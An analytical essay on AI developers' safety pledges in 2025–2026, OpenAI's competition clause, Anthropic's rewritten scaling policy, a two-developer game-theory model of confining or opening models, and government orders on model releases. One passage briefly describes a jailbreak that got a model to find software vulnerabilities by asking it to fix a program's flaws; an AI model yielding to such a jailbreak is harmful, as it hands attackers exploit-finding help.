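Written pledges are meant to hold even when a restriction puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

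There is a reasonable argument for this clause. If attackers can already get a dangerous ability from a competitor, withholding it protects few people and keeps OpenAI's honest customers from using it. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it defended Fable by pointing out that other public models could find the same software flaws.

The least careful developer then sets the standard. Suppose, on an invented scale, that three developers have safeguards of strength 10, and one of them drops to 4. The other two can each drop to 5 and still claim to be more protective. Each can also truthfully say that its change adds little to the risk, because the first developer's drop already created most of it. But three weak systems give attackers more chances than one, and nobody has promised to return to 10 if the first developer does.

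OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. The most useful condition is that OpenAI must announce an adjustment, because outsiders can then at least object. When OpenAI released Astra, it relied on its own safeguards and didn't invoke the clause.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards then available, the company would pause development until it had better ones. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version puts more weight on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

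Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company wouldn't help. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made this case to TIME. Anthropic also argued that one company probably couldn't meet some of the strictest security standards without government help, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped when it wrote the first version.

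Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that he welcomed the emphasis on openness. But he worried that losing clear thresholds could let the danger grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the rewrite *The end of voluntary pauses*.

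Another problem is that the new condition will rarely apply. By November 2026 at least three companies had models so similar that each could win on some benchmarks, so it would be hard to call any of their leads significant. A company most needs a promise to stop it from giving in when the race is close, because it then has a lot to lose by pausing. A developer with a large lead can pause without losing much, so promising to do so commits it to little.

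Anthropic's reasoning may still be correct. If a company expects its rivals to continue, pausing would do little for public safety, and making a promise it intends to break is worse than making none. The old policy was also less strict than it sounded, because Anthropic itself decided whether its safeguards were adequate.

The companies' actions later in the year did not closely match their pledges. Anthropic kept Mythos restricted and took its internal tests offline after weakening its pledge. OpenAI, whose pledge made an explicit exception for competition, scrapped a flagship model. Both were responding to test results and the summer's incidents, and perhaps to the prospect of regulation.

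### A game with two developers

Anthropic's argument about pausing alone has a simple mathematical form. Suppose two developers each decide whether to confine a new model or open it to the internet, tools and customers. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell lists the value to developer A first and to developer B second.

| | B confines | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A confines** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
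| **A opens** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If two competing developers both confine their AI systems, each earns a moderate profit and serious accidents are unlikely. If only one opens its system, it takes most of the customers. If both open their systems, neither gains an advantage, and both face a higher risk of accidents and the public reaction that would follow.

If B confines, A gets 6 by opening and 4 by confining. If B opens, A gets 2 by opening and 1 by confining. Opening is better for A in either case, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to B, so both open and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both confined.

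Now suppose that any developer that opens pays a penalty of 3, such as a fine.

| | B confines | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A confines** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A opens** | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

If B confines, A now gets 4 by confining and 3 by opening; if B opens, A gets 1 by confining and −1 by opening. Confining is therefore the dominant strategy, so both developers confine and get 4. Neither incurs the penalty, but both are better off because it exists. This explains how a company could sincerely ask for regulation while doing what it wants regulators to stop.

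The penalty has to be greater than 2, the amount a developer gains by opening while its rival confines. It also has to be likely. Suppose the penalty is 3 and a regulator detects only half of all violations. The expected penalty is then 1.5, so opening alone is worth 4.5, still more than the 4 from confining. To deter opening with a penalty of 3, the regulator must catch more than two-thirds of violations.

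Developers might manage without a regulator if they expect to face the same choice many times. Suppose each confines its system as long as the other always has, and both open theirs permanently after any breach. Let w be the chance of another round after the current one. Confining is worth 4/(1 − w), while a breach is worth 6 now and 2 in each later round, or 6 + 2w/(1 − w). Confining is the better choice if w is above one-half. When w is 80%, confining is worth 20 and a breach 14. When w is 20%, confining is worth 5 and a breach 6.5. Two rivals who expect to compete for years can therefore cooperate, but a company that thinks the next model may decide the race has little reason to confine its system.

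The result depends on the payoffs. If opening is quite safe, each developer might get 5 when both open, and a regulator would have nothing to fix. People who oppose a slowdown often believe something like this. The payoffs also differ between abilities. Releasing a model's full hacking skills would attract few customers and lead to lawsuits and government action, so the penalty in effect already exists. That may be why Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted those skills while competing hard on everything else.

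### Pacing, the White House accord and "brakes"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for cooperation of this kind in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

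Altman's reply counts against the assumption that a rival will carry on regardless of what a careful developer does. But both companies accepted evaluators, the least demanding of the three steps. Evaluators make breaches easier to detect, which helps if the developers are playing a repeated game or if somebody else punishes breaches, but they add no punishment themselves. Slowing development would be a much bigger sacrifice, and an explicit agreement between competitors to delay products could also raise problems under competition law.

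The November releases suggest that little had changed. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Each company advertised better results at a lower price. OpenAI did skip a release in between, but it attributed this to that model's test results, not to an agreement with Anthropic.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

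In the game, the accord changes the payoffs only to the extent that signatories fear embarrassment. An auditor's public criticism could drive away a company's customers or raise its insurance premiums, and if the resulting loss exceeded 2, the accord would work. But the reported terms don't guarantee that critical findings will become public. The terms also concern how companies supervise themselves, so a signatory could follow all of them and still release its models as fast as it liked.

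Three days before the signing, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported. This ruled out the general penalty that would make Amodei's proposal enforceable. A defender of Trump's position could say that the real game is between countries. If the US government penalised American developers and China did not penalise its own, the Americans would be left with a payoff of 1. Anthropic used the same argument, on the scale of a single company, for dropping its commitment to pause. In both cases the argument is weak because it assumes that the other side won't respond to restraint, which can't be tested without trying it.

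### Governments that tighten and loosen

Despite this general refusal, Trump's administration had already stopped the release of one model. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received an order under export-control powers to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

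The order gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that consisted mainly of asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks isn't currently possible, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. But it repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

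Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He didn't say what had changed in the model, so it isn't clear whether the government relaxed the controls because Fable had become safer.

A government can impose confinement more easily than a developer because it doesn't lose the sales. But this order was a poor substitute for the penalty in the game. If Anthropic's account is right, the order punished one company for a weakness that its competitors shared, and a developer can't avoid a penalty by being careful if models from less careful rivals stay on sale. The government's intervention was milder with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI previewed the model with a small group of partners, whose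 names it shared with officials, before releasing it more broadly.

The Defense Department had pressed Anthropic in the opposite direction earlier in the year. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company's terms barred it from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Amodei refused the department's demand in a public statement on 26 February, two days after the new scaling policy took effect. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined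 to suspend a separate designation.

Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms that limited the customer's use of the model rather than confining the model itself. The case still tests the fourth premise, because few customers have more power over a developer than the US government. Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost the department's business. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified military work. This resembles the outcome of the game in which one developer confines its model and the other takes the customer, although OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

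The government punished Anthropic in February for restricting its models too much and in June for restricting them too little. Each time, officials cited national security, and OpenAI could keep selling to the customers Anthropic had lost.
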